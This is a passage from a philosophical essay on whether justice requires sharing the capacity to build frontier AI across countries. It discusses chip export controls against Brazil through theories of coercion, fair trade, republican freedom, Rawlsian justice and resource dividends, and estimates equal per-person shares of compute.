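An agency that licensed chip imports would be in a similar position. Brazil could refuse to join, but it would then get no advanced chips. By Cohen and Sabel's reasoning, the agency would owe Brazilians an explanation of its standards and a way to influence those standards. It could still turn down Brazil's application, and it would not have to give Brazil as many chips as the United States has.

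Export controls have become more inclusive before. As Kumar writes in Völkerrechtsblog, the Western bloc ran its Cold War controls through a committee called CoCom, in which the affected states had no part. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996, with more members, published lists and regular reviews. But Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so since 2022 Russia has in effect been able to block new controls on advanced chips. The United States adopted controls outside the arrangement instead. Giving a say to everyone affected can therefore give a veto to the states that others want to restrain. Cohen and Sabel avoid this problem by asking for less than a veto, but a country could then be heard every year without ever changing the outcome.

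The WTO gives Brazil little help against chip controls, because its main agreement on goods has broad exceptions for national security. A WTO panel has rejected the American position that each state alone decides whether an exception applies, but it left states a lot of discretion. No panel has yet ruled on AI chips, and the WTO's appeals body no longer functions. The United States can therefore belong to a common system of trade rules and still control chips almost as it likes.

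### Coercion at the border

Blake and Nagel connect equality with state coercion. Abizadeh accepts Blake's connection for the sake of argument, but asks why it should favour fellow citizens, since states also coerce foreigners, on a vast scale, by keeping them out. If a state must be concerned with how badly off the people it coerces are compared with others, the United States owes that concern to a Brazilian whom its guards turn back.

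Blake replies that each form of coercion "requires a distinct form of justification". A tax law and a locked gate are both coercive, but a government may justify them differently. Abizadeh then looks for a difference that could explain why only the tax law requires concern for relative shares.

Borders, like domestic law, shape the whole course of a person's life, as shown by the migrants who sell everything they own and risk their lives to cross them. The relevant difference may instead be that a state coerces its own members through a legal system, while it deals with foreigners largely as the executive sees fit. Abizadeh calls this argument perverse, because it implies that a state would owe people less if it coerced them without the protection of law. Blake's best answer is that private law, which covers property, contracts and compensation for harm, settles the terms on which people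 produce and exchange things. Abizadeh replies that borders also help to settle those terms, for example for migrant workers.

Abizadeh makes a similar complaint about Nagel, who says that immigration rules need no justification because the state does not ask foreigners to accept them. By that logic, a tyrant who ruled by force alone, without claiming to represent anyone, would escape the demands of justice. Nagel interprets ruling in people's name broadly enough to include colonial governments, which leaves fewer such cases. But Abizadeh points out that some must remain, or the condition that a state rule in people's name would add nothing to the condition that it coerce them.

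This is a strong argument against limiting duties of equality to members of the same state, as Blake and Nagel do. It is not an independent argument for equality, because Abizadeh borrows the premise that coercion requires concern for relative shares and does not defend it. Someone who shares Sangiovanni's doubts about that premise can accept everything Abizadeh says about borders and still deny that Americans owe Brazilians equality.

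Chip controls also differ from immigration rules in whom they threaten. Border guards stop migrants directly, whereas export rules threaten American or Taiwanese sellers with penalties, leaving a Brazilian buyer unable to find a willing seller. If coercion has to work through threats, the United States coerces the sellers but not the buyer.

### A wider definition of coercion

Laura Valentini, in *Coercion and (Global) Justice* (2011), thinks a definition of coercion in terms of threats is too narrow. A robber who says "your money or your life" takes away some of his victim's freedom, but so does a thief who empties her house while she is out. If freedom is what matters, it would be odd to demand a justification only from the robber. Valentini therefore proposes two broader definitions.

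- *Interactional coercion* occurs when an agent foreseeably and avoidably limits someone's freedom in a non-trivial way, compared with the freedom that person would have had if the agent had not intervened.
- *Systemic coercion* occurs when a system of rules has that effect on some people, compared with their freedom without the system.

Someone who locks the front door without knowing that her flatmate has forgotten her keys does not coerce the flatmate, because she could not have foreseen locking her out. Someone who eats the last biscuit doesn't coerce anyone either, because the loss is trivial. A chief executive who dismisses half the staff does coerce them, even if the firm would otherwise have gone bankrupt. The executive owes them an explanation, and avoiding bankruptcy may be a good one.

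For Valentini, calling something coercive means that it needs a justification, but leaves open whether it is wrong. Blake's test for threats and offers differs because it requires first establishing what the other side was entitled to. Valentini rejects such tests as a guide to when justice applies because they imply that the state does not coerce a criminal whom it rightly imprisons.

Systemic coercion can occur without a single coercer. Valentini describes a society whose laws do not discriminate but where widespread prejudice leaves black citizens with much worse schools and jobs. Everyone who sustains such a system by complying with its rules is responsible for it, though people who do what they reasonably can to change it are not to blame. For chip controls, those responsible might include the Dutch and Japanese governments, which the United States has recruited as partners, and, to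 a lesser degree, a Taiwanese factory that complies because refusing would ruin it.

Valentini thinks that Blake and Nagel have also mistaken the remedy for the cause, because states often exist to control coercion that was there before them, such as the effects of unregulated markets. Similar coercion now occurs between countries. When governments compete for capital by cutting taxes, each finds it harder to pay for social justice at home, although no world government has ordered the cuts. Valentini concludes that such arrangements can be criticised as unjust. The remedy might be fairer bargaining at the WTO or limits on farm subsidies, and need not be a world state or a global difference principle. A later survey by Ronzoni and Valentini, *Global Justice and the Role of the State*, likewise separates the state's role in carrying out principles of justice from its supposed role in justifying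 them.

The wide definition makes it easy to show that something is coercive, so showing this establishes little. Valentini accepts that even a democracy coerces the person who would have been dictator under another system. That person is entitled to a justification, but one is easy to give.

It is less clear what the global poor could demand as a justification. Philosophers who agree that the global order is coercive can disagree about whether the poor should have enough or as much as everyone else. Tan (2014) explains in *Sufficiency, Equality and the Consequences of Global Coercion* that Nicole Hassoun, another philosopher who thinks the global order is coercive, derives duties of humanitarian aid from this coercion. Valentini asks for more than statists would give but less than full equality. Tan accepts her account of coercion for the sake of argument but objects that she has not shown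 why the duty should stop short of equality. Valentini (2014) responds to this objection in *Two Pictures of the Global-justice Debate*.

### Fair gains from trade

The American philosopher Aaron James bases duties between states on trade instead of coercion. In *Fairness in Practice* (2012), he describes international trade as a practice in which countries rely on common markets to raise their national incomes. Because that is its purpose, its fairness depends on how countries divide the gains, measured against what each country's income would have been in isolation. James argues that they should share these gains equally, after adjusting for differences in size, resources and level of development, unless an unequal division is better for the poorer countries.

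Suppose two countries would have incomes of 100 and 40 without trade and have 120 and 50 with it. Ignoring James's adjustments, the gains from trade total 30, and the richer country gets 20 of that. An equal division would give each country 15, for incomes of 115 and 55, and the poorer country could ask for more than half. The richer country would still be about twice as rich, because the principle divides only the gains from trade. A global difference principle would apply to their entire combined income of 170.

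James also holds that trading countries must protect people from the harm that trade does, so that nobody ends up worse off than if her country had not traded at all. This standard protects some victims of AI better than others. An accountant in São Paulo who loses her job to an American system may well be worse off than she would have been without trade, but a call-centre worker in Manila who loses hers may not be, because trade created her job.

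A ban on building frontier AI could make Brazil's gains from trade unfair. If Brazil sells soya and iron ore in open markets but has to buy its AI from one or two foreign companies at a high price, much of what it gains from exports will go to those companies. Under James's principle, Brazil could demand a lower price or a share of their revenue. The principle does not directly require anyone to lift the ban, so Brazil might receive a fair share of the gains and still have no control over the technology.

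### Three arguments against "silicon borders"

*Silicon Borders*, an essay in The Cairo Review (2025), applies the work of James, Valentini and Beitz to AI. Silicon borders are a dominant power's unilateral restrictions on trade in AI infrastructure, meaning chips and data centres, training data, large models, and the services through which customers reach those models. The essay describes this infrastructure as tending towards a natural monopoly, a market that a single provider can serve most cheaply. Building a large model is expensive (over $100 million for GPT-4, counting research and staff), while serving one more customer costs almost nothing and brings in data for improving the next model. A country that loses access to the leading supplier may therefore find few alternatives, though smaller models could remain competitive.

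The essay first appeals to a level playing field, arguing that trade should offer fair gains to everyone who takes part and that a rule that is fair between some countries may be unfair to others. James's example is strict protection for patents and copyright, which suits developed countries but deprives poorer ones of fair gains. Similarly, chip controls that the United States aims at China can disadvantage developing countries that nobody meant to restrain.

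The essay then argues, loosely following Valentini, that silicon borders are coercive because governments and companies decide alone who gets access. If the effects are severe enough, the people in charge fail to treat everyone with equal respect.

The remaining argument comes from Beitz's idea that interdependence creates duties of justice. AI infrastructure is man-made, but the essay compares it to energy, water and trade routes. On this view, if everyone in a shared economy needs a resource, it has to be distributed fairly.

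These arguments differ in strength. The argument from fair gains depends on how much a country has lost. The AI Diffusion Rule did little damage because BIS never enforced it, but the licence requirement that now covers Brazil may do more. The coercion argument shows, on Valentini's own terms, that the controls need a justification, but leaves open whether there is a good one. A household needs water but not its own waterworks, so the comparison with water supports a claim to use AI more than a claim to build it.

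The Cairo Review also presents the case for the controls. Adversaries could use AI for weapons, espionage and cyberattacks, and a democracy has reason to stay ahead of an authoritarian rival. An American lead of a few years might also give developers time to work on safety instead of racing, which could benefit the whole world.

The essay gives three replies. First, claims of justice may be strict requirements rather than interests to weigh against security. Second, the controls may not work, since Nvidia designed a chip, the H20, to comply with them, and China has an incentive to develop its own technology. Third, governments can turn powers they acquired for security to other uses, such as economic pressure or surveillance at home.

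The doubts about effectiveness have held up fairly well, since American models lead by only months and Chinese buyers have ordered few of the chips they are still allowed to import. The point about balancing is weaker, because people whom a dangerous system would harm may also have a strict claim, and calling Brazil's claim strict does not settle which claim should take priority.

The essay recommends that governments restrict trade only in truly strategic technologies and check whether the controls achieve their purpose. The United States has judged buyers individually before. In the 1980s the Pentagon opposed selling a supercomputer to India, which had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union. After years of debate, the Commerce Department licensed the sale of a mid-powered one.

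### The power to cut a country off

The essay gives the example of Ukraine, whose army depends on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk has said that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off", and the United States has reportedly used this dependence as leverage in negotiations. The arrangement seems wrong because somebody else can decide to end the service. James would have little to object to, since Ukraine has the service and may be paying a fair price for it.

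Republican political philosophers, who have nothing to do with the American party, define freedom as the absence of domination. The standard illustration is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave would be largely free if freedom meant only the absence of interference, but republicans say he is unfree because the master could change his mind at any time.

In "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit extends this idea to states. Other states, private companies or international bodies can dominate a state even if they never interfere with it. Pettit's argument is about states that represent their people, so the generals in the earlier example could not use it to demand the freedom to build. In "What is a Free State?" (2016), Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni likewise want states to be free from outside domination and to avoid dominating their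 own citizens. They think globalisation has made it harder for states to protect this freedom separately, so states also need common institutions.

Domination depends a good deal on the form of access. If Brazil rents a model over the internet, the supplier can stop the service at once, and the Cairo Review notes that companies tend to restrict more than the law requires. Chips already in Brazil are harder to take back. If Brazil also holds a copy of an open model, which anyone with the file can run in a capable data centre, no foreign supplier can switch it off. Brazil could therefore be freer, in the republican sense, with a few thousand chips and an older model than with a generous subscription to the best system in the world.

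Republican theorists need not demand that every state be able to build frontier AI. A democratic law does not dominate a citizen who shares control over it, and a ban could likewise avoid dominating Brazil if Brazil shared control over the ban. Republicans would have a reason to support limits if unrestricted building let one country dominate all the others. But they would reject a two-tier regime that only the permitted states controlled, however well those states behaved. They would also object to the American power to add countries to a list of chip buyers that need a licence, because the Secretary of Commerce has to consult only other officials in the same administration.

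### Denial of chips, force and consent

Whether enforcement creates duties of justice depends partly on what the enforcing states do. Brazil might fail to get the chips it needs in several ways:

- Nvidia decides not to sell to Brazil.
- The United States forbids Nvidia to sell to Brazil.
- The United States threatens a Taiwanese factory that wants to sell to Brazil.
- The United States and China threaten to impose sanctions on Brazil, or to destroy its data centres, if it builds.

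If coercion requires a threat against the person whose freedom is at stake, only the last of these coerces Brazil. By Valentini's definition, the threat to the factory also coerces Brazil, because it removes an option Brazil would otherwise have had. Nvidia's own refusal does not coerce Brazil, since Brazil is no less free than it would be if Nvidia had never considered the deal.

The order to Nvidia is the difficult case. If the United States is like a single trader, the order is just a refusal to sell. If Nvidia is a separate seller, its government has come between two willing parties. International law favours the first description, because it generally recognises a state's right to control what leaves its territory, as Kumar notes. Morally, the second seems closer to the facts when the company wants to sell and its government does not own the chips. Even so, this means only that the United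 States owes Brazil a justification, not that Brazil has a right to the chips.

The restriction must also be non-trivial. A country that could not power a frontier data centre this decade loses little now if others forbid it to build one, but it may lose a great deal if the ban is permanent.

A treaty that two powers enforce on Brazil by threats is coercion on almost any definition. Blake can accept this and still deny that it creates a duty of equality, because a ban on one activity does much less to determine people's relative shares than the whole legal system Americans live under. The two powers might justify the treaty by showing that it prevents serious harm, goes no further than necessary and holds their own companies to the same safety standards.

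This answer is convincing as long as frontier AI is a small part of economic life. If AI systems come to do much of the world's work, a ban on building them would help determine what Brazilians can produce and what their labour is worth. It would then have much the same effect as private law, and Abizadeh's reply to Blake would be hard to reject.

Blake also says that international institutions do not coerce individuals in the way that states do. That might be true of sanctions on Brazil's government. If the treaty required Brazil to prosecute its own engineers, Brazilian officials would coerce them under foreign pressure. If foreign inspectors could close a data centre and fine its owners, the regime would coerce individuals directly, and Blake's distinction would no longer apply.

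Nagel holds that coercion creates an egalitarian duty only if the coercer acts in the name of the people it coerces. *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a set of course notes from Pomona College, applies this to a foreigner whom a government stops from selling to willing buyers. She cannot demand to know why citizens may sell freely and she may not. By the same reasoning, a Brazilian stopped from buying chips could not demand a justification either.

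Valentini objects that a highwayman does not claim to act in his victim's name either, yet he surely has to justify himself. She is right that the lack of such a claim is no excuse, but her example does not show that the victim is entitled to equality. The highwayman wrongs him by taking his money, and giving it back would be enough. Nagel can therefore concede that states must justify a ban to Brazilians, if only by showing that it respects their human rights, while denying that states owe them an equal share of anything.

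Powerful states would probably prefer that Brazil signed the treaty, and they might then say that Brazil had consented. Valentini's discussion of the WTO helps to explain why that consent may not be enough to justify the treaty. Taken alone, an invitation to join the WTO gives a poor country an extra option, but the country accepts because the WTO's rules have become dominant and staying out would mean almost no trade. She compares this to a worker who takes a badly paid job because the alternative is hunger. The employer's offer makes the worker better off, but the system that left the worker no other choice still needs a justification.

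The case against relying on consent is stronger when the state making the offer also created the bad alternative. Suppose a man blocks the only road into a village and sells passes. Drivers would rather buy a pass than turn back, but that doesn't make the toll fair. The AI Diffusion Rule was similar because the United States offered to relax a cap it had imposed. By Valentini's definition, the cap was coercive even if the United States owed nobody any chips, although preventing the diversion of chips to hostile buyers might have justified it.

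International law allows more pressure than these philosophers do. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if a state obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force. Developing countries wanted the same rule for economic pressure, but the conference that adopted the convention issued only a separate declaration condemning such pressure. If Brazil signed a treaty under threat of losing access to chips, the treaty would therefore probably be binding.

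### From a justification to an equal share

If Brazil cannot get a ban lifted, it can at least demand a justification. Valentini would require one, and Cohen and Sabel would also require a hearing. The states that enforce the ban would have to publish their reasons and evidence, answer Brazil's objections, and change the rule if the reasons no longer held. The reasons would also have to fit the rule. If the United States exempts American-owned companies in Brazil from its licence requirement because it worries that other buyers will pass chips on, it needs to show that Brazilian-owned companies are more likely to do so. Even if the justification is good, Brazil might receive no compensation.

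James would ask for fair terms. If Brazil has to buy AI because it is not allowed to build it, the price should leave Brazil a fair share of what both sides gain. Fair terms require more than a justification for the ban, because the permitted states might have excellent safety reasons for it and still have no good reason to let their companies charge a monopoly price.

Republicans would ask for protection against a supplier cutting off access arbitrarily, such as a contract that the supplier cannot break for political reasons, or a copy of an adequate model in Brazil's own data centres. Countries could also pool money for shared computing, as the Cairo Review suggests for the Middle East and North Africa. Cheap access would not replace this protection, because a supplier selling at cost could still threaten to end access during a trade dispute. A secure contract could still have unfair terms,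 such as a ruinous price fixed for twenty years.

Equal shares require a further premise, such as the one Abizadeh borrows from Blake. Someone who rejects that premise can still support all the other demands. Even if the argument for equal shares succeeds, the claim belongs to individual Brazilians and concerns how well off they are compared with others. The permitted states could therefore perhaps satisfy it by sharing the income from frontier AI while keeping the ban on building it.

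## Whether the capacity to build frontier AI is a good that justice must distribute

Income from frontier AI could replace the freedom to build it only if people value both for the same reasons. A government that takes a farmer's field can pay her what the field would have earned, but it can't compensate a citizen this way for taking her vote, because she didn't value the vote for income. So it matters whether people value the capacity to build frontier AI for the income it brings, like the field, or for other reasons, like the vote. Capacity here means having the means to build frontier AI, not just the freedom to build it, which is the development right.

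### Something people want whatever else they want

Rawls's primary goods are useful to people with very different aims. A priest, a farmer and an engineer can all use more income, but hardly any individual has a use for 100,000 AI chips. For most people, the capacity to build frontier AI matters as a form of wealth, and it would count as wealth under the difference principle. The principle would therefore favour clinics over a data centre if Brazil's poorest people would gain more from clinics.

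Access to finished AI systems is a better candidate for a primary good than the capacity to build them, since people may come to need AI whatever their aims, much as they need to be able to read. They would then have a claim to use AI, but they could use it without being able to build it, just as people can learn to read without owning a printing press.

### Part of the basic structure

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, applies Rawls's principles to AI and argues that it has become part of the basic structure of society. Courts use algorithms to help decide who gets bail, banks use them to decide who gets a loan, and welfare offices use them to decide who gets housing.

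Gabriel finds two reasons in Rawls for applying distributive justice to such AI systems. They strongly affect people's life chances, and they affect what Rawls calls *background justice*. Even if each transaction in a market is fair, a long series of them can leave some people so poor that they must accept whatever terms the rich offer, and institutions have to correct this. An AI system can help correct the problem or make it worse. For example, if a bank charges a borrower more because its system labels her as risky, she becomes more likely to default.

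Gabriel argues that AI systems in these roles must meet Rawls's standards for major institutions. Citizens must be able to know and accept the reasons for using them, so developers should test the systems and explain them in plain language. The systems must respect basic liberties, which may now include a right to privacy, since Rawls allowed the list to change with a society's technology. They must promote fair equality of opportunity, which may mean correcting for existing disadvantages as well as ignoring race and sex. Under the difference principle, they must also do more for the worst-off than any alternative design would. Gabriel thinks taxing the winners afterwards is not enough, because a system's design can also damage people's self-respect, which money may not restore.

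These standards concern how a society uses AI and do not directly determine which societies may build it. Courts are also part of the basic structure, and justice requires them to treat people justly without requiring that everyone get a share of a court. Gabriel's argument likewise implies that principles of justice regulate AI, but not that the capacity to build it is a good they distribute.

There may still be an indirect argument for building. Suppose Brazil's welfare office uses an American model to decide claims. The government owes claimants an explanation, which it cannot give if the supplier refuses to let it test the system. Brazil would then need a right of inspection or its own copy of the model. It would need to build a system only if no supplier agreed to either, and a system for welfare claims might not need to be near the frontier.

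Gabriel also argues that citizens should have a say in any technology that affects them strongly enough, whether or not it belongs to the basic structure. If this applies across borders, Brazilians have a claim to a say in what American companies develop. Gabriel writes only about citizens of one society, though, and a statist would object to extending the argument to foreigners.

The argument from background justice might also apply between countries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ronzoni (2009) asks whether the way states use power over one another gives them a reason to create a global basic structure, rather than whether one already exists. Suppose twenty years of ordinary chip sales left most countries unable to refuse whatever terms a supplier offered. By Ronzoni's reasoning, states might then have to set up institutions to correct this, even if each sale had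 been fair.

### What people are able to do and be

In the *capabilities approach*, the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge justice by what people are able to do and be, rather than only by the resources they have, because people differ in how much they can get out of the same resource. For example, a free AI tutor helps a girl in São Paulo more than it helps a girl in an Amazon village where the electricity often fails. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, and holds that everyone should reach a minimum level of each.

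Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, use this list to assess how AI affects low- and middle-income countries. Some of the harms they describe come from producing AI. Tin mining has damaged farms and coral reefs on Indonesian islands, and workers in Kenya earned less than two dollars an hour labelling violent and sexually abusive material to make ChatGPT safer. They also describe unequal access to AI's benefits. More than half of online content is in English, and in 2023 researchers found that ChatGPT made more errors in languages with little online text, such as Javanese. Sahebi and Formosa conclude that AI puts "downward pressure" on the capabilities of people who may already be near or below the minimum.

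The evidence does not show that AI makes people in these countries worse off on balance. Sahebi and Formosa chose the clearest cases of injustice and did not add up the benefits. They acknowledge that phones and fridges also depend on harmful mining. The language tests used a model that is now several generations old. But the balance matters less if justice requires that everyone reach a minimum, because cheaper software for other people does not make up for a miner's ruined health.

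Sahebi and Formosa suggest that developers assess a system's effects on capabilities before deployment, and that governments share the benefits of AI, regulate mining and set labour standards. They also want investment in digital infrastructure and in AI for neglected languages. They do not propose a right to build frontier AI, although they expect poorer countries to become dependent on the leading companies. This is consistent with their approach, because a patient needs an accurate diagnosis and a nurse who can act on it, and where the developer trained the model makes no difference to her health. The next section covers whether miners and data workers have a further claim because they helped to produce AI.

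Within this approach, the best argument for building frontier AI appeals to control over one's environment, which includes taking part in the political choices that govern one's life. If a foreign supplier decides how AI works in Brazilian schools, Brazilians may have too little of this control. But Portugal has no frontier developer, and few people would say that the Portuguese lack the minimum as a result. Once everyone has reached the minimum, someone who holds only this view has no objection to one country owning most of the world's compute.

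### Oil, land and data centres

Two well-known arguments for sharing productive assets between countries concern natural resources. Beitz's *resource redistribution principle* would apply even if countries never traded. Some countries have oil and others do not, and nobody earned the difference. Rawls considers the distribution of talents arbitrary too, but Beitz thinks resources are a clearer case because a talent is part of the person who develops it and builds a life around it, whereas oil lies in the ground until someone takes it.

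Beitz imagines an international original position in which the parties do not know what resources their country has. He argues that they would protect themselves against having very few. Each person would start with an equal claim to the world's resources, and unequal shares would be acceptable only if they most benefited those who received least. The aim is to give every society a fair chance to establish just institutions and meet its members' basic needs.

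Pogge's *global resources dividend*, a development of his resource tax, leaves each country in control of its resources. Brazil could leave its oil under the seabed, but if it sold or used any, it would pay a small part of the oil's value into a fund for the world's poor. Pogge compares the stake of the poor to preferred shares, which pay a dividend but usually carry no vote. Sellers would probably pass much of the cost on to buyers, so the dividend would partly be a tax on consumption. Pogge later estimated that a 1 percent dividend would raise $300 billion a year, or about $250 for each person in the poorest fifth of humanity. Countries that paid could put duties on trade with those that refused.

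These arguments are hard to extend to frontier AI because people made it. A government that shares out newly found oil takes nothing from anyone who worked to create the oil, but an AI company can say that its engineers and investors created its models. Frontier AI is like a talent in that someone had to develop it, but like oil, it is not part of any person.

Data centres use natural resources, including copper, water and the air that absorbs their emissions. Pogge's dividend would already cover these, but they are a small part of what makes a country powerful in AI. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models trade in computing services among 85 countries. Hardware makes up most of the cost of producing compute and sells at world prices, so that cost varies by only 12 to 20 percent between countries. Some developing countries with cheap power could produce compute at low cost,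 but modest problems with finance, regulation or buyers' trust would erase their advantage. A country therefore gains much less from a large river it can dam than from an oil field.

A supporter of sharing could argue from luck instead of nature, since nobody born in California earned the companies founded there before her birth. This argument applies equally to inherited roads, universities and factories, so it supports sharing inherited wealth in general, which Beitz and Pogge already argue for. Someone who rejects their argument but thinks everyone has a claim to unowned oil has no obvious reason to treat data centres like oil. The resource arguments therefore add little to the case for sharing frontier AI.

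Pogge's idea of a levy is easier to apply to AI than his justification for it. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing companies a percentage of what they bill customers for *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model processes. Cloud companies, which already keep records of computing use, would check the figures. Each country would collect the tax on use within its borders, so Brazil could tax American models running on computers in Texas.

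This tax would do less for the poorest than Pogge's dividend. Countries would receive money roughly in proportion to their use of AI, so Chad would probably collect very little. If American companies raised their prices in Brazil to cover the tax, Brazilian customers would be paying their own government. Irwin and colleagues leave to further research how much of the tax companies would pass on to customers. They also discuss the objection that leading AI states could veto the tax.

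### A lead that nobody can share

These arguments treat AI as useful in itself, but governments also want it in order to be ahead of others. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will affect the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. A good is *positional* if its value to one holder depends on how much of it others have. For example, standing up at a concert gives someone a better view only if others stay seated.

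Suppose two countries can have up to ten units of AI capacity between them. Each unit is worth 1 to its owner for ordinary uses such as medicine. For each unit of lead, the country that is ahead gains another 2 and the other country loses 2, for example through weaker bargaining power.

| Units held by A and B | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 9 + 16 = 25 | 1 − 16 = −15 | 10 |
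| 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When the countries divide the units equally, A loses the 16 that it gained from its lead. B is no longer harmed by that lead, but it does not gain 16 from a lead of its own. A country can therefore demand that nobody be ahead, but it cannot demand an equal share of being ahead, because a lead cannot be shared equally.

In the last row, B is much better off than at the start, even though nobody has given it anything and total capacity has fallen from 10 units to 2. If being behind does enough harm, a country may gain from a rule that holds everyone back. But such a rule is a bad way to share the ordinary benefits, because both countries have less medicine than they would with five units each.

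The example assumes that B loses exactly as much from A's lead as A gains. This may be roughly true when the two negotiate over tariffs. It would be false if A's lead deterred a third country from attacking either of them, since B would then benefit from A's lead too.

Military power is the clearest case of a positional good. Few people think justice requires equal shares of weapons. A claim to security is more plausible, and a small country might be safer with a reliable ally than with an equal arsenal. If frontier AI were only a weapon, the relevant principles would be those of self-defence and arms control. But the same general-purpose model may help one user design a vaccine and another plan an attack, so a government cannot easily share its medical uses without also sharing its use as a weapon.

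### Chips and copies

How much the leading states give up by sharing also depends on whether they share chips or model weights. Brazil cannot use a chip while it is training or running an American model. If Brazil gets 100,000 advanced chips, other buyers have 100,000 fewer until factories make more, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a single Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in American data centres. Weights can be copied, so an American company could give Brazil its best model and still have it.

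A company can therefore refuse to share chips because it needs them, but it cannot give that reason for withholding weights. It could argue that it has to recover its development costs, which may justify charging for the weights but hardly justifies a permanent refusal. It could also point out that it cannot take a copy back if thieves steal it or the buyer misuses it. Or it might want to stay ahead. Any number of countries can use the same weights, but sharing them would end the company's exclusive access.

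A copy of the model's weights would let Brazil run and adapt the model, if it had enough chips, but would not give it the capacity to build the next one. Sharing chips spreads the means to build models as well as access to them.

### What an equal share would be

Someone who thinks justice requires equal shares of frontier AI could mean an equal right to build it, equal compute for each person, a part in a joint project, or an equal share of the income from it.

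Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from a research group that tracks the industry, puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of around 20 million H100 chips. An equal division among the world's population of about 8.2 billion would give one chip to every 410 people.

| Country | Approximate population | Equal share in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1.46 billion | 3.6 million |
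| United States | 345 million | 840,000 |
| Brazil | 213 million | 520,000 |
| Switzerland | 9 million | 22,000 |

The actual distribution is very different. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China. If those shares hold for the whole 20 million, the United States has about 14 million H100-equivalents.

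If the world's compute were divided equally per person, Brazil would have about ten times as many chips as the AI Diffusion Rule would have let it import under its basic cap. Its 520,000 H100s, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, could do all the arithmetic used to train GPT-4 in a little over a day. GPT-4 is far from the frontier now, but Brazil could clearly build something substantial. Switzerland would have less than half of its cap under the rule, while India and China together would have over a third of the world's compute. Dividing compute equally among people would therefore leave states with very different amounts. If every state received the same amount instead, Tuvalu would get about 100,000 chips, or roughly ten for each inhabitant.

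A country would also have to keep adding computing power to maintain an equal share. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total grew at that rate and Brazil's stock stayed the same, Brazil's share would fall from 2.6 percent to about 0.4 percent in two years.

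A further difficulty is that companies own most compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest, but Epoch AI notes that companies seem to own most of these too. A government that wanted its country's equal share would therefore have to buy it, tax its owners or take it from them. Having the chips on its territory would not by itself give it control over how they are used.

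A joint project would avoid dividing the chips. Copying a frontier model costs far less than training one, so if many countries paid for a single training run, each could have a copy of the model. This would waste much less than having every country train its own. But the project would need a host country, which could seize the data centre, and a voting rule, under which Brazil might be outvoted.

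Sharing income would be simpler still. It suits the view that the capacity to build frontier AI is a form of wealth, and Brazil could spend the money on whatever its people needed most. But the money would not give Brazilians a say in how foreign companies design the systems they use, or make up for being vulnerable to a rival with a large lead.

### How few states could use a right to build

An equal right to build would be much easier to grant than equal compute, but very few states could use it. According to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Even China has much less hardware than the United States. According to Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026), China had only three of the sixty or so largest AI data centres that companies had opened or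 were building by July 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that smugglers had brought in perhaps a third of China's compute by the end of 2025.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost and power needs of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year. It projects that if this continued, the largest one in 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and need nine gigawatts, nearly two thirds of the full capacity of Itaipu, the dam that Brazil shares with Paraguay. Brazil might find the power, but paying for the supercomputer would be harder, because its whole economy produces only a little over $2 trillion a year and its government must also pay for schools and hospitals.

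Most developing countries have even less room to spend on AI. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, points out that many of their governments already have high debts and cannot afford expensive AI industrial policies. He thinks they would do better to help businesses adopt AI.

Better algorithms could make training cheaper, and Brazil might then be able to match today's best systems within a few years. But the leading companies could use the same algorithms with many more chips, so Brazil might still be well behind the frontier at that point. Of more than 190 states, only the United States and China can clearly exercise a right to build frontier AI now. A few rich countries, or a group such as the European Union, might join them if they were willing to spend enough.

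### What an unused right is worth

Rawls distinguishes between a liberty and its *worth* to a person, which depends on her means to use it. Rich and poor citizens are equally free to travel, for example, but the rich can travel further. Within a society, Rawls thinks the difference principle compensates the poor for this inequality, because it gives them more means than any other arrangement would. His law of peoples has no difference principle, so nothing in it would compensate Brazil if the country's equal right to build frontier AI were worth very little.

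Even so, a country may have good reason to keep a right that it cannot use. One reason is bargaining power. While every state is free to build frontier AI, no other state will offer Brazil anything for that freedom, because each already has its own. But if the United States and China want Brazil to sign a treaty giving up that freedom, Brazil can ask for model access or voting rights in return. It could not do so if they had already excluded it without its consent.

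The treaty's supporters might offer Brazil little if they knew that it could not build frontier AI anyway. But a permanent promise is worth more than a promise for this decade, because nobody knows what Brazil will be able to afford in 2045. The supporters would also have a reason to want Brazil's signature even if it had no frontier developer of its own, because an American company that wanted to escape the treaty's limits might move its training to a country that had not signed.

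A treaty could even let countries sell their unused rights. It could cap the total compute for frontier training and give each country permits in proportion to its population, as some carbon trading proposals do with emissions. Brazil would get about 2.6 percent of the permits and could sell any it did not use, turning an equal right into income. But the richest states might buy nearly all the permits, and the generals in the earlier example could sell their country's share and keep the money.

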